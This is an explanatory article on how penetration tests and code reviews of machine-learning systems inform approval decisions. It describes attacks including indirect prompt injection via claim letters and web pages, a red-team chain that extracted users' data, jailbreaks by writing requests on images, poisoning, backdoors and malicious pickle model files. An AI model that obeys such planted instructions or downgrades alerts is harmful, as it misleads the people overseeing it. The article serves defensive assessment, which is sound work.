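# Penetration Testing and Code Review as Evidence for Approving Machine-Learning Systems

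## The two tests and the decision they inform

Penetration testing and code review are two ways of looking for security flaws in a computer system. In a penetration test, people attack the system with its owner's permission and within agreed limits, to find out what a real attacker could do. In a code review, people or software tools examine the system's source code for security flaws. Both methods were developed for ordinary software, but organisations now also use them on machine-learning systems, whose behaviour depends partly on code that programmers wrote and partly on what a model has learned from data. The results matter most when someone has to decide whether to approve such a system for use.

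### Who approves a system

The approver decides whether a system may run. In a company, the approver may be the head of security or a risk committee. In US federal agencies, it is a senior official called the authorizing official, who works under rules from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for those agencies. An agency needs a valid authorisation to put a system into operation or keep one running, according to NIST's answers to common questions (2016). To ensure accountability, NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) requires a senior official to determine whether the security and privacy risk of running the system is acceptable. Butler and Douglas, in *Authorization to Operate Field Guide*, a handbook for teams that build government software, stress that the official explicitly accepts that risk.

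The approver's decision concerns residual risk, not whether the system is free of flaws. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a security framework from the US research organisation MITRE, defines residual risk as the portion of risk that remains after an organisation has applied its security measures. Somebody has to accept that risk, pass it on or manage it in some other way, for example through insurance or contingency plans.

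The decision is usually approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. Crucial Exams summarises the NIST rule behind these outcomes in its *ISC2 Governance, Risk and Compliance (CGRC) Practice Question*, a study aid for security staff. The written decision must also give the authorisation's end date and the terms under which the system may run. Those terms can restrict how people use the system, require particular safeguards, or oblige the owner to report regularly.

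Approvers rarely test anything themselves. Under the NIST framework, they receive a package with an executive summary, a security and privacy plan, one or more assessment reports, and a plan of action and milestones, which is a schedule for fixing known weaknesses. Approvers see the results of penetration tests and code reviews in the assessment reports. The other evidence an approving body wants depends on the sector and the country.

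### Penetration test, code review and their neighbours

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), NIST's general manual on the subject, divides security assessment into testing, examination and interviewing. Testing means running something under specified conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. Examination means inspecting or analysing it, and interviewing means talking to the people involved. A penetration test is testing and a code review is examination, which explains much of the difference between them.

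Penetration testers imitate real attacks to get round a system's security features. Most tests look for combinations of weaknesses, because several flaws that seem minor separately may together open a route to something valuable. A successful test demonstrates that testers with a given starting point and level of access reached particular data. It can also show how skilled an attacker would have to be and whether the defenders noticed. The work takes great expertise and can damage the system, so the parties first sign rules of engagement, which fix the targets, permitted methods, hours, contacts and conditions for stopping. NIST's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* page, describes the outcome as a degree of resistance within constraints such as time, resources and skills, so a different team with another month might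 get a different result.

Code reviewers can see what penetration testers often have to guess. They can follow paths through the program that no attacker has yet found, and for custom-built applications Scarfone and colleagues consider source code analysis more efficient and cheaper than testing from outside. They add that reviewers cannot detect defects in the interfaces between components, or problems that arise when someone compiles, links or configures the software. For example, a login check may be correct in the source code but switched off in the installed product. The term "code review" also covers very different amounts of work. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SA-11* page, again in NIST's wording, lists manual code review and static analysis (automated examination of code without running it) as separate approaches. An approver who reads only that a "code review"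 took place cannot tell whether an engineer spent three weeks on it or a tool ran overnight.

Three other activities often appear in the same reports.

Vulnerability scanning is the automated search for known flaws. A scanner identifies the software on a machine and compares it with a database of weaknesses. This is quick, but Scarfone and colleagues warn that it raises many false alarms and misses many flaws. Scanners also rate each flaw in isolation. For example, one might rate a file server as a moderate risk because it would send any passwords unencrypted, even though the server is open to the public and uses no passwords.

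An audit checks whether an organisation meets a given set of requirements. Auditors rely largely on documents such as policies, security plans, configurations and logs, and need not try to break anything. Examiners who review these documents are more likely to find weaknesses in policy and configuration than penetration testers, who have limited time.

AI red teaming is harder to define because two professions use the term differently. Among security specialists, a red team plays a particular adversary. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) describes an exercise with a defined goal, often covert, in which the team may use any technique a real attacker might try, within legal and ethical bounds. A penetration test is narrower and concentrates on chosen components. AI developers use "red teaming" more broadly. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks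 on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines it as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, including undesirable behaviour and the risk of misuse. Such a red team may spend weeks testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice without testing the server it runs on.

Even the term "penetration test" has changed in meaning. The 2008 manual covers networks, computers and applications. Harguess and Ward also include manipulating images, trying to get a language model to ignore its restrictions, and copying a model by using its answers. A report labelled "penetration test" may or may not therefore include attacks on the model itself.

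### The parts of a machine-learning system

A hypothetical insurer illustrates what an attacker could target. It uses a large language model, which has learned to read and write from large amounts of text, to read claim letters together with customers' policy documents. The model can trigger small payments by itself, but larger ones go to a claims handler. The insurer also uses a smaller model, a fraud classifier, to estimate how likely each claim is to be fraudulent, and retrains it every month on the outcomes of recent claims.

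The whole product is the machine-learning system, and the two models are only components of it. Its parts are:

- training data, the examples from which a model learns (for the fraud classifier, past claims and how they ended)
- training code, the programs that prepare those examples and fit the model to them
- weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model computes
- serving software, which passes inputs to the model and carries its output onward, along with the machines and networks underneath
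- prompts, the written instructions for the language model, including the system prompt that the developer places ahead of all other text
- retrieved content, the material that the system fetches while it runs, here letters and policy documents
- tools, the functions that the model can call, here the payment function
- human users, here the claims handlers who act on what the models produce.

Kressel and colleagues use four elements, which they regard as a complete set: environment, platform, model and data. Their "data" means data for training and tuning, so the set has no obvious place for an incoming claim letter or the claims handler. The longer list is safer for a system that reads mail from strangers and pays out money.

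In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rule that the program applies, and a reviewer can read it. The fraud classifier's code contains no rule about which claims are suspicious. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, point out that the data encode the model's requirements, because they describe the desired relation between inputs and outputs. Two insurers could run identical training code and get classifiers that flag different claims, because their customers have different histories. A reviewer who has read every line of the code knows how the model learns, but can't yet tell what it has learned, because that is stored in the weights. Kressel and colleagues call models essentially opaque. They also warn that AI systems, unlike traditional IT, often behave in non-deterministic ways, so assessors who apply traditional IT criteria may miss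 important threats. Harguess and Ward note that a model may respond differently when a tester repeats the same input, which makes testing harder.

Language models add a further difficulty because they receive data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this fact. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database its commands and its data separately. But the insurer's language model receives the developer's instructions and the claimant's letter as one stretch of text, and has to infer which part contains the instructions to follow.

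### The attacks

The following names come from the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance, but as of January 2026 it was the only publication attached to NIST's project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025).

- Evasion attack: the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it. A fraudster might reword a false claim until the classifier lets it pass.
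- Poisoning: the attacker tampers with training, most often by adding or changing training data, so that the model learns something the attacker wants.
- Backdoor: a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger of the attacker's choosing, such as an odd phrase in a claim.
- Model extraction: the attacker works out a model's design or weights, typically by sending it many queries and studying the answers. The usual product is a copy that behaves much like the original.
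- Membership inference: the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training data, and so, for instance, whether a certain person once made a claim.
- Direct prompt injection: a user of the system enters instructions that override those of the developer.
- Indirect prompt injection: the attacker hides instructions in content that a language model will read, and the model follows them.

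A prompt injection is direct if the user enters it and indirect if it arrives in other material the model reads. At the insurer, the users are claims handlers and the model reads claim letters, so hidden instructions in a letter are an indirect injection. If the insurer let customers chat with the model, the same instructions typed into the chat window would be a direct injection. The distinction affects the scope of a test, because a team permitted to attack only the chat window won't test for injections in letters.

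These attacks require different kinds of access. Evasion requires only control of one's own input, which every claimant has. Extraction and membership inference usually require sending queries and seeing the answers. To exploit a backdoor planted through poisoned data, an attacker has to influence both the training data and a later input. Someone who controls the training code can also plant a backdoor. Attackers also combine methods. For example, a fraudster who has extracted a good copy of the fraud classifier could rehearse an evasion attack in private before submitting a real claim.

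Poisoning is a more realistic threat to systems that keep learning. Vassilev and colleagues concede that it is difficult to carry out in the real world, but they report several cases. Attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted near-identical samples of a ransomware family to the malware-checking service VirusTotal, which then misclassified that family. Both attacks relied on the systems being regularly updated with newly received material. The insurer's fraud classifier is also updated this way, every month, and some of the people who supply its training data stand to profit from its mistakes.

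The taxonomy leaves out conventional break-ins, though machine-learning systems are just as vulnerable to them. A thief who copies the weights from a badly protected server gets a better result, with less effort, than one who uses model extraction as researchers study it.

### What makes a test result evidence

In cryptography, designers can sometimes prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that many defences are adopted because they appear to work. Approvers therefore depend on tests and reviews. A result counts as evidence only if it comes with a claim, a method, conditions and limits.

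To be useful to the insurer's approver, a claim about a test's result must state the threat model, method, conditions and limits. "The system withstood prompt injection" states none of these. The threat model describes who the attacker is, what access they have and what they want. For example, the report might say that an outsider who can send claim letters, but has seen neither the system prompt nor the weights, cannot make the language model trigger a payment that the policy does not cover. The method might be that two testers spent ten days sending 400 letters with hidden instructions. The conditions include the test environment and the versions of the model, the prompt and the payment function. The environment matters because testers usually work on a copy, as Harguess and Ward observe, and results from a copy with a different payment limit may not apply to the live system. The limits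 in this example are that the testers put nothing into the policy documents and did not attack the fraud classifier. NIST's template for rules of engagement already has a heading for assumptions and limitations, so there is little reason for the final report to omit them.

The claim may also need a numerical threshold. Attacks on models often succeed only partially, and Harguess and Ward give the example of an input that lowers a classifier's accuracy by 10%. Whether that drop counts as a finding depends on what the classifier is for. If the insurer has not said beforehand how many fraudulent claims it will accept letting through, the testers will have to decide for it, or the approver will decide after seeing the result.

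Penetration testers stop when their budget runs out, but Scarfone and colleagues note that attackers can take as long as they need and use methods that testers avoid for fear of disrupting the system. The system may also change after the test. For example, a fraud classifier tested in March may have new weights in April, after retraining on data that nobody had seen at the time of the test.

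## What a penetration test of a machine-learning system covers

In a penetration test of a machine-learning system, testers use established methods to attack the computers and software around the model, and they also try to make the model itself behave in ways that help an attacker. Scarfone and colleagues divide penetration testing into four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The same phases suit machine-learning systems, although testers have more to look for and must repeat their attacks more often.

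### From scope to retest

In the planning phase, before any attack begins, the testers and the owner settle the scope and the rules of engagement, and management approves them in writing. The rules list the targets and the systems that testers must leave alone. The insurer might exclude its live payment function, for example, because a successful attack would send out real money. The rules also give the network addresses that the testers will use, so that security staff can tell the test from a genuine attack. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that testers who find a real intruder stop work on the affected systems while the organisation responds.

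The parties also agree on the testers' starting position. Testers acting as outsiders receive little more than the addresses of their targets and gather the rest from public sources. Testers acting as insiders start within the network, usually with an ordinary employee's access. Neither position quite fits a claimant, who has no account at the insurer but can submit text that its language model reads. The insurer should therefore write the claimant's position into the rules.

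The discovery phase begins with reconnaissance, in which testers find out which machines are running, what services they offer and which software versions they use. They compare the results with databases of known vulnerabilities, as a scanner does, and with their own experience. Checking against experience is slower but can find new or obscure flaws. In a machine-learning system, testers also need to learn which model is in use, what content it retrieves and which tools it can call.

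In the attack phase, testers try to exploit the flaws they suspect. A successful exploit proves that the flaw is real, but often yields only limited access or a piece of information. Testers then return to discovery and use what they gained to look for the next step. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team chained flaws this way. The testers first used prompt injections, written in a language rare in training data, to identify a product's internal functions. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data.

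The parties can agree that testers will stop just before an action that would cause damage. At the insurer, they might stop once a false payment has reached the queue.

Reporting happens throughout the other phases. Testers log what they do and immediately tell the owner about critical flaws. At the end, they write a report in which they describe each flaw, rate its risk, recommend a repair and include anything else the approving body requires.

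Testers should check the owner's repairs. According to Scarfone and colleagues, a retest can verify a repair only if it copies the original test exactly. Even an exact copy may mislead when the system is a language model, because the same attack can succeed once and fail the next time. Testers therefore need to repeat the attack many times and compare its success rates before and after the repair. They should also try other wordings, in case the developer has only blocked one phrase and left the weakness in place. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect repeated rounds of attack and repair to work better than a single round, partly because repairs can introduce new risks.

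Some owners skip the retest and ask the responsible staff to sign a statement that they have completed the repairs. This is cheaper, but the statement is then the approver's only evidence that the repairs were made.

Scarfone and colleagues thought in 2008 that one penetration test a year might be enough, given the cost and the danger to live systems, with lighter tests in between. The insurer retrains its fraud classifier twelve times a year, so it could keep the full test annual and repeat a fixed set of attacks on the classifier after each retraining.

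### What the ordinary method finds

Machine-learning systems need servers, accounts and storage like any other software, and testers find familiar mistakes in them. The following are typical:

- Exposed inference interface: inference means running a trained model on new inputs. If the interface accepts requests from anyone, outsiders can use the model at the owner's expense or send the queries they need for model extraction.
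- Badly protected model registry: a registry stores trained models and their versions. An intruder who can read it can steal the weights, and one who can write to it can swap the model for another.
- Open notebook: data scientists write and run code in notebooks, which they often reach through a web browser. A notebook without a password lets anyone who finds it run code on the machine underneath.
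- Unprotected training cluster: a cluster is a group of machines that share the work of training. If it accepts jobs from anyone on the internal network, an intruder who controls one office computer can run code on all of them.
- Over-privileged service account: programs use service accounts to reach other systems. The insurer's letter-reading service needs to read policy documents, but its account may also have permission to change them.
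- Leak between customers: several customers share a system, and one of them can obtain another's data.

Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) name several of these flaws and consider conventional penetration testing the right way to look for them, although the rest of their paper, *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, proposes extending it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe one such flaw, which Microsoft's testers found in an application that used generative AI to process videos. The testers scanned the services behind the application and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free program for converting video. They then uploaded a malicious video file through the application's ordinary upload function. The old version of FFmpeg allowed a server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Because those requests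 came from inside the network, they could reach resources closed to outsiders. The application's response gave the testers details of those resources, which an attacker could have used to gain further privileges.

The testers did not have to influence the model. The developers updated FFmpeg, which removed the known flaw, and moved it into an isolated environment without network access, which limits the damage from any future flaw.

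The security company NVISO describes a 2026 flaw in how LiteLLM separates customers. LiteLLM is software that passes an application's requests to language models from different suppliers, and the flaw, CVE-2026-89032, is in its cache isolation. A cache stores earlier answers so that the system need not compute them again, and isolation keeps each customer's stored answers separate. If isolation fails, a normal request can return an answer prepared for another customer. Testers with a single test account may never notice such a flaw, so the rules of engagement should give them at least two.

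A service may leak its answers even if it encrypts them correctly. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research by Weiss and colleagues on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, which send their answers in short pieces of text called tokens. An eavesdropper could work out the length of each token from the encrypted traffic and use the lengths to reconstruct the answers accurately. The weakness lay in how the services transmitted data, so changing the model would not have removed it.

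### The four layers of the OWASP guide

Testers who want to go beyond these flaws can use the *AI Testing Guide* from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP (2025) released the first version on 26 November. The guide sorts its tests into four layers, and there are 32 tests, going by the file names in OWASP's public repository.

| Layer | Tests | Examples | What testers might try at the insurer |
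|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Direct and indirect prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data, disclosure of the system prompt | Hide instructions in a claim letter |
| Model | 7 | Evasion, poisoned training sets, membership inference | Reword a false claim until the fraud classifier passes it |
| Infrastructure | 6 | Supply-chain tampering, resource exhaustion, theft of a model during development | Replace a software package that the training code downloads |
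| Data | 5 | Exposure of training data, removal of data while the system runs, gaps in a dataset | Retrieve past claims through the language model |

The layer names are a poor guide to what testers have covered. The test for poisoned training sets belongs to the model layer, the test for poisoned fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) belongs to infrastructure, and the test for model extraction belongs to the application layer. An approver who asks for "the data layer" would get neither poisoning test, so asking for individual tests by name is safer.

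The guide also goes well beyond security. OWASP's stated aim is trustworthiness, and about ten of the 32 tests concern topics such as bias, hallucinations, explainability and consent. These are important to the insurer's customers, but a team with ten days could spend most of that time on them and hardly attack anything. The guide also has gaps in conventional security. None of the titles of its six infrastructure tests mentions open notebooks, stolen passwords or over-privileged accounts, so an owner still needs an ordinary penetration test.

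### Penetration as induced behaviour

Testers of ordinary software usually know when an attack has worked because they can, for example, read a file that should have been closed to them or run commands on a server. It is harder to tell whether an attack on a model has worked, because the model always produces some output, and many of its outputs are flawed even without an attack.

NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit* (2026) proposes setting bounds on a system's behaviour instead of expecting one exact output, with checks at input, processing and output while the system runs. Someone still has to decide where those bounds lie, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues derive them from the system's purpose. They define penetration as inducing behaviour that violates an operational objective, which is an outcome or limit that the system has to preserve even under attack. A learned model must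 have shaped that behaviour, and the attack must be feasible under a stated threat model.

Their main example is an assistant in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up information on threats, recommends how serious each incident is and can start prepared responses. The attacker has no password and no access to the model's weights or system prompt, but can influence material that the assistant reads, such as a web page, an email header or a log entry. The test has six steps:

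1. Define the operational objectives. Here, the assistant must not downgrade, close or fail to escalate a serious incident without sufficient evidence and a human analyst's confirmation. "The assistant should be trustworthy" would be too vague to test.
2. Map the behaviour that affects each objective. This includes the assistant's summaries, severity ratings and changes to tickets, because an analyst may act on any of them.
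3. Identify the ways in which the attacker can influence that behaviour. The attacker in the example can register a domain and put up a web page that tells automated systems to treat related alerts as false alarms.
4. Define what counts as failure. The assistant fails if, for example, it rates the incident below the threshold for escalation or leaves signs of a break-in out of its summary. A clumsy sentence does not count.
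5. Run the scenarios. Testers first process an alert without hostile content, to confirm that the assistant escalates it. They then add the attacker's text and process the same alert repeatedly.
6. Report the evidence that connects the attacker's action with the violated objective.

If the assistant follows the planted text, a real attack may continue while the analysts look elsewhere. The attacker has not broken into any of the security team's systems, so a tester who looked only for stolen passwords or control of a server would report no findings.

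The example is a scenario, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues give no success rates for it. Their baseline is also weak, because one successful run without hostile content cannot show how often the assistant makes the same mistake without an attack. Suppose the assistant underrates the incident in 30 of 100 runs with the planted text. That would be a serious finding if it never did so in ordinary runs, but if it did so equally often in those runs, the test would give no evidence that the text had an effect. Testers should therefore repeat the baseline as often as the attack.

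The method allows five results. The testers may confirm penetration, or find that it depends on a particular configuration. The attacker may influence behaviour without violating an objective, a result called behavioural susceptibility. The model may fail without any feasible attack, or the testers may observe no penetration under the stated threat model. These grades help an approver distinguish worrying behaviour from a demonstrated loss.

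### Which errors count, and whether the term stretches too far

The definition excludes most model errors. A model may fail because its inputs no longer resemble its training data, because the data were noisy, or because a case is ambiguous. For example, if the fraud classifier misjudges the first claims for electric bicycles after the insurer starts to cover them, the problem is model quality. The same wrong output may be evidence of penetration if a fraudster rewords a false claim until the classifier passes it, but only if the error violates an objective the insurer has set, such as a limit on how many known types of fraud may get through.

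This exclusion keeps a penetration test manageable, but it leaves some harms to other tests. Microsoft's team also imitates ordinary users who run into failures by accident. For harmful content, Bullwinkel and colleagues think an accidental failure is probably worse than one an attacker has to provoke. An approver who sees "non-security model failure" in a report should ask who is dealing with it.

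An attack that uses a permitted input can still count as penetration. SQL injection also arrives through a form that anyone may fill in, and Scarfone and colleagues include it among the flaws that penetration testers exploit. Penetration testers have always tried to get around security measures, and the assistant's duty to escalate serious incidents is one such measure.

The insurer's system is harder to classify. Suppose a claimant sends a letter with no hidden instructions, only a lie about a stolen bicycle, and the language model pays the claim. This meets the definition of a penetration, because an adversary has used a feasible path to induce behaviour that violates the objective of paying only valid claims. But if a claims handler had believed the same letter, everyone would call it fraud. Better checks on evidence would help against the lie, whereas hidden instructions call for limits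 on what a letter can make the model do. An owner can distinguish the two cases only by writing narrower objectives, for instance that the model must never treat text in a letter as an instruction.

In another respect, the definition is too narrow. Allahbakhsh and colleagues present conventional penetration as a special case of their definition, but a thief can copy customer records or model weights from a server without changing the model's behaviour. Read literally, the definition excludes one of the worst things that can happen to a machine-learning system. Allahbakhsh and colleagues clearly want such break-ins to count, so the definition should mention them.

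The result of a test also depends on who writes the objectives. An owner with a long list will have more penetrations than an owner with a short one, even if their systems behave identically. Owners are asked to set objectives before testing begins, which prevents them from dropping an objective after a bad result but not from choosing easy ones. The approver should therefore read the objectives before the test.

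*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found that significant questions remained about what "red teaming" meant, and argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on security theatre. "Penetration" could become just as loosely defined. A report can avoid much of the confusion by stating whether testers gained access to a protected resource, induced harmful behaviour, or did both.

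### Ordinary flaws and model flaws

Some security practitioners consider all this a distraction, because attackers will exploit an old server flaw before they attack the model. Microsoft's experience gives this view some support. By October 2024, its AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, and Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that many discussions of generative AI security overlook existing vulnerabilities, such as outdated components, passwords left in source code and poor error handling. They also found that attacks on whole systems often worked better than attacks on the model alone.

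Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that basic techniques often worked as well as, or better than, the gradient-based attacks used in much academic research. Gradient-based attacks calculate from a model's internals how to alter an input. They need a great deal of computing and usually full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not give. In one operation, a model that usually refused dangerous written requests often complied when testers placed the same kind of request as text on an image. The team also cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who examined 100 web pages that may have been designed to deceive a machine-learning detector of phishing (the theft of passwords through fake sites). The attackers had used tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos.

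These findings show that attackers need not be sophisticated, but not that ordinary software flaws matter most. Writing text on an image, for example, is a simple attack, but it targets the model. Of the five case studies in the Microsoft paper, only the FFmpeg case involves a conventional software flaw. The paper gives no count of flaws by type and advises teams to look for both conventional flaws and flaws in the model. Cobalt's *State of LLM Application Security Report* rates 32% of the findings in its tests of language-model applications as high or critical risk, but a severity rating does not show whether a flaw was in a model or in the software around it.

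Bullwinkel and colleagues divide the work more usefully by advising teams to assume that a language model given untrusted input may produce any output. Testers at the insurer can then take a successful prompt injection for granted and examine its consequences, such as whether the model's output can trigger a payment above the limit or reach another customer's policy. These consequences depend on permissions and checks in ordinary software, which ordinary methods can test well. The success rate of injections is still worth measuring, but it matters less if a successful injection can do little.

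For the fraud classifier, by contrast, testers have to find out how easily an attacker can make it pass a false claim. If nobody looks at the claim again, nothing will limit the loss.

The Microsoft team also starts from a possible harm and works backwards to the attacks that could cause it, much as the six-step method does. This saves effort by ruling out attacks that are unlikely to work. For example, some large models can read instructions in an encoding such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, but a smaller model may not understand them, so testing it with them would probably waste time.

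### How the model drops out of scope

Owners often describe scope as a list of machines, applications and accounts. The list may include the server that runs the language model even if testers have no permission to send the model hostile text. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want the authorisation to specify which behaviour testers may challenge and how, for example whether they may alter retrieved documents, poison test data or trigger tools. Owners' worries are also an unreliable guide to scope. According to Help Net Security's *We know GenAI is risky, so why aren’t we fixing its flaws?*, many professionals think first of data leaks and model manipulation, but penetration tests uncover different problems.

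An outside supplier may also refuse permission. Scarfone and colleagues note that when part of a system runs on someone else's network, the network's owner usually has to consent to the test in writing. If the insurer rents its language model and the supplier forbids attacks, the testers can still replace the model with a small program that returns hostile output and check whether the payment function rejects it. This is a fair test of the insurer's own safeguards, but it doesn't show how easily a claimant could manipulate the real model, and the report should not suggest that it does.

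More often, testers are allowed to attack the model, but only in a copy of the system. Scarfone and colleagues warn that testers can miss vulnerabilities because test and live environments usually differ. With a machine-learning system there are more possible differences, since the copy may have other weights, another system prompt, fewer documents or weaker tools. To protect privacy, Scarfone and colleagues suggest replacing sensitive personal data with invented data for testing. This works well for a customer database, but if the insurer retrains its fraud classifier on invented claims, the testers will be attacking a different model. The insurer would do better to copy the live weights into the test environment and guard them as carefully as the original, since weights can reveal something about the records used to train the model.

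Defences around the model can also distort the result. Scarfone and colleagues have seen administrators tighten settings for a test and loosen them afterwards. A firewall may also block test traffic before it reaches its target. At the insurer, a filter might stop all the testers' letters before they reach the language model. The result would be good evidence that the filter stops those letters, but no evidence about the model. If the rules of engagement allow some runs with the filter switched off, the approver can also learn what happens when a letter gets past it.

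## What a code review of a machine-learning system covers

Code reviewers examine what programmers wrote for the system: the scripts that collect data and train the models, the software that loads and runs them, and the code that assembles prompts and acts on the models' answers. They usually also check the outside libraries this code depends on. At the insurer, a code reviewer could read the rules of the filter that stopped the testers' letters and work out which letters would get past it.

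### Manual review, static analysis and dependency checks

Reviewers rarely have time to read every line with equal care, so they first decide where an attacker could do the most harm. *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) describes how the security company Trail of Bits did this for YOLOv7, a model that detects objects in images. Two consultants drew up a threat model, which included a list of possible attackers such as users who send images to a finished model, suppliers of training data and programmers who contribute malicious code. Two other consultants then read the code with those attackers in mind, concentrating on functions that handle external input.

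In manual review, the reviewer follows input from where it enters the program to where it is used, looking for checks along the way. The reviewer also needs to know what the code is for. Otherwise, they could miss that an insurer's payment function never compares a payment with the customer's policy, because every line in the function may look correct.

Static analysis tools search the code for patterns that often indicate a flaw, such as a call to a function that runs text as a command. They can find every instance of a known pattern, including in files nobody would have chosen to read. They are much worse at detecting missing checks, because only the insurer knows which checks its payments need. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers flaws of this kind, which break the implicit rules for how software should work but rarely cause the failures that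 automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. An approver who reads "automated review" should therefore ask whether it means pattern matching or a language model.

A dependency check covers code the developers did not write. IQT's *AI Assurance* describes one for FakeFinder, a system for detecting faked videos. The auditors listed every library with its version, matched the list against databases of known vulnerabilities, and checked whether each vulnerability was exploitable in FakeFinder. The last step takes the most work, but the results are hard to interpret without it. Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security company Ada Logics, found known vulnerabilities in the dependencies of 20 of the 25 popular open-source AI projects they reviewed in late 2024 and early 2025. Five projects had 100 or more vulnerable dependencies,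 though in a few cases most of these were in example code that users were unlikely to put into production.

### What to read in each part

Reviewers of data-ingestion code check where the data come from, who can change them, and whether the program verifies that it received the right files. A program can verify a file by calculating a checksum, a short value based on the file's contents, and comparing it with a value from a trusted source. YOLOv7 had a function that downloaded and unzipped a dataset from any web address, and some of its connections were unencrypted, so an attacker on the network could have altered the data on the way. Korczynski and Korczynski found no project among their 25 that verified checksums, signatures or the origin of outside data. At the insurer, the reviewer should also find out who can record a past claim as honest, because the fraud classifier learns from those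 records.

Training scripts often run with wide access to data and expensive machines. YOLOv7's script read the model's layout from a configuration file and passed parts of it to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, so anyone who could replace the file could run commands on the training machine. Reviewers should also read the step that exports the finished model. Crighton and colleagues found that the way YOLOv7 used tracing could produce an exported model that behaved differently from the original. Tracing records the operations a model performs on a sample input, so it can lose steps that apply only to other inputs. Results from attacks on the original model may therefore not hold for the exported one.

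Reviewers check serving code for limits on the size and type of inputs, checks on who is sending a request, and separation between customers. Poor input checks in YOLOv7's serving code could cause a division by zero that stopped the server. A reviewer can also see whether a cache stores each answer under the customer's identity or only under the question.

Prompt templates are short texts with gaps for the user's message or a retrieved document. They determine which text the model treats as the developer's instructions, even though they may look like configuration. Korczynski and Korczynski found that one application joined all messages into one string and used markers to show which came from users and which from the developer. It did not remove such markers from users' text, so an attacker could end the user's message early and add a false message marked as the developer's. The reviewer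 should check that the program neutralises markers in outside text, though this does not stop a model from following instructions that contain no markers.

For each tool the model can call, the reviewer compares what the tool permits with what the task needs, and looks for the code that enforces the limit. A successful injection may remove the insurer's payment limit if it appears only in the system prompt, but the model's answer can't override a limit enforced in the payment function. The function should also take the customer's identity from the session, not from text the model wrote.

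Microsoft's red team advises assuming that a model's output could be anything, so reviewers should treat it as untrusted and trace where it goes next. A summary that the claims handler reads in a web browser could contain a script, and text that the program inserts into a database query could change the query. These are old flaws with well-known remedies, but programmers can miss them because the text seems to come from their own system.

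### A model file that can run code

Python programs often save a trained model as a pickle file. Pickle is Python's built-in method for storing objects, and a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding them. These instructions can call other functions, such as one that runs a system command. Python carries out the instructions while it loads the file, so anyone who can supply the file can run code on the machine that opens it.

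The flaw in YOLOv7 looked harmless. One function took the name of a model, downloaded the matching file if it was not already on the machine, and passed it to `torch.load`, the standard loading function of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. At the time, `torch.load` relied on pickle. A reviewer would notice that the function loaded the file without checking who had made it or whether anyone had changed it. The reviewer would then need to find out who can write to the download site and what the account that runs the program is allowed to do.

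The attack is hard to notice from outside because a malicious file can also contain a working model. Crighton and colleagues describe a file that sends the victim's passwords to the attacker and then loads the model as usual. At the insurer, someone with write access to the model registry could replace the fraud classifier with such a file. The classifier would score claims as before, while the added code read customer records using the serving software's permissions. Accuracy tests would show nothing unusual, and running them would also execute the malicious code on the test machine.

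Crighton and colleagues rated the flaw high in severity but also high in difficulty to exploit, because the attacker must first get a file to the victim. They recommended using a restricted loading mode called `weights_only` and scanning pickle files before loading them. For the longer term, they advised switching to a format that cannot carry code.

One such format is safetensors. A safetensors file has a header that lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory and executes no code from the file. The application's own code defines the model's structure, so reviewers can read it there.

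Because the loader could still contain mistakes, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI had it reviewed before they relied on it. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports on the review, and Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023) lists two weeks of effort for it. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the reviewers found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. They did find missing checks that allowed one file to be valid in two formats at once, and the developers corrected this. The three organisations then moved towards making safetensors their default. The format became a project of the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026 (Linux Foundation, *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*, 2026).

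Changing the format of the weights does not remove every route for an attack. Someone has to convert old pickle files, and HiddenLayer, an AI security vendor, described a weakness in the service that did this for Hugging Face's users. Files that accompany the weights can also be dangerous. YOLOv7 would have run code from its configuration file even if its weights had been in safetensors format.

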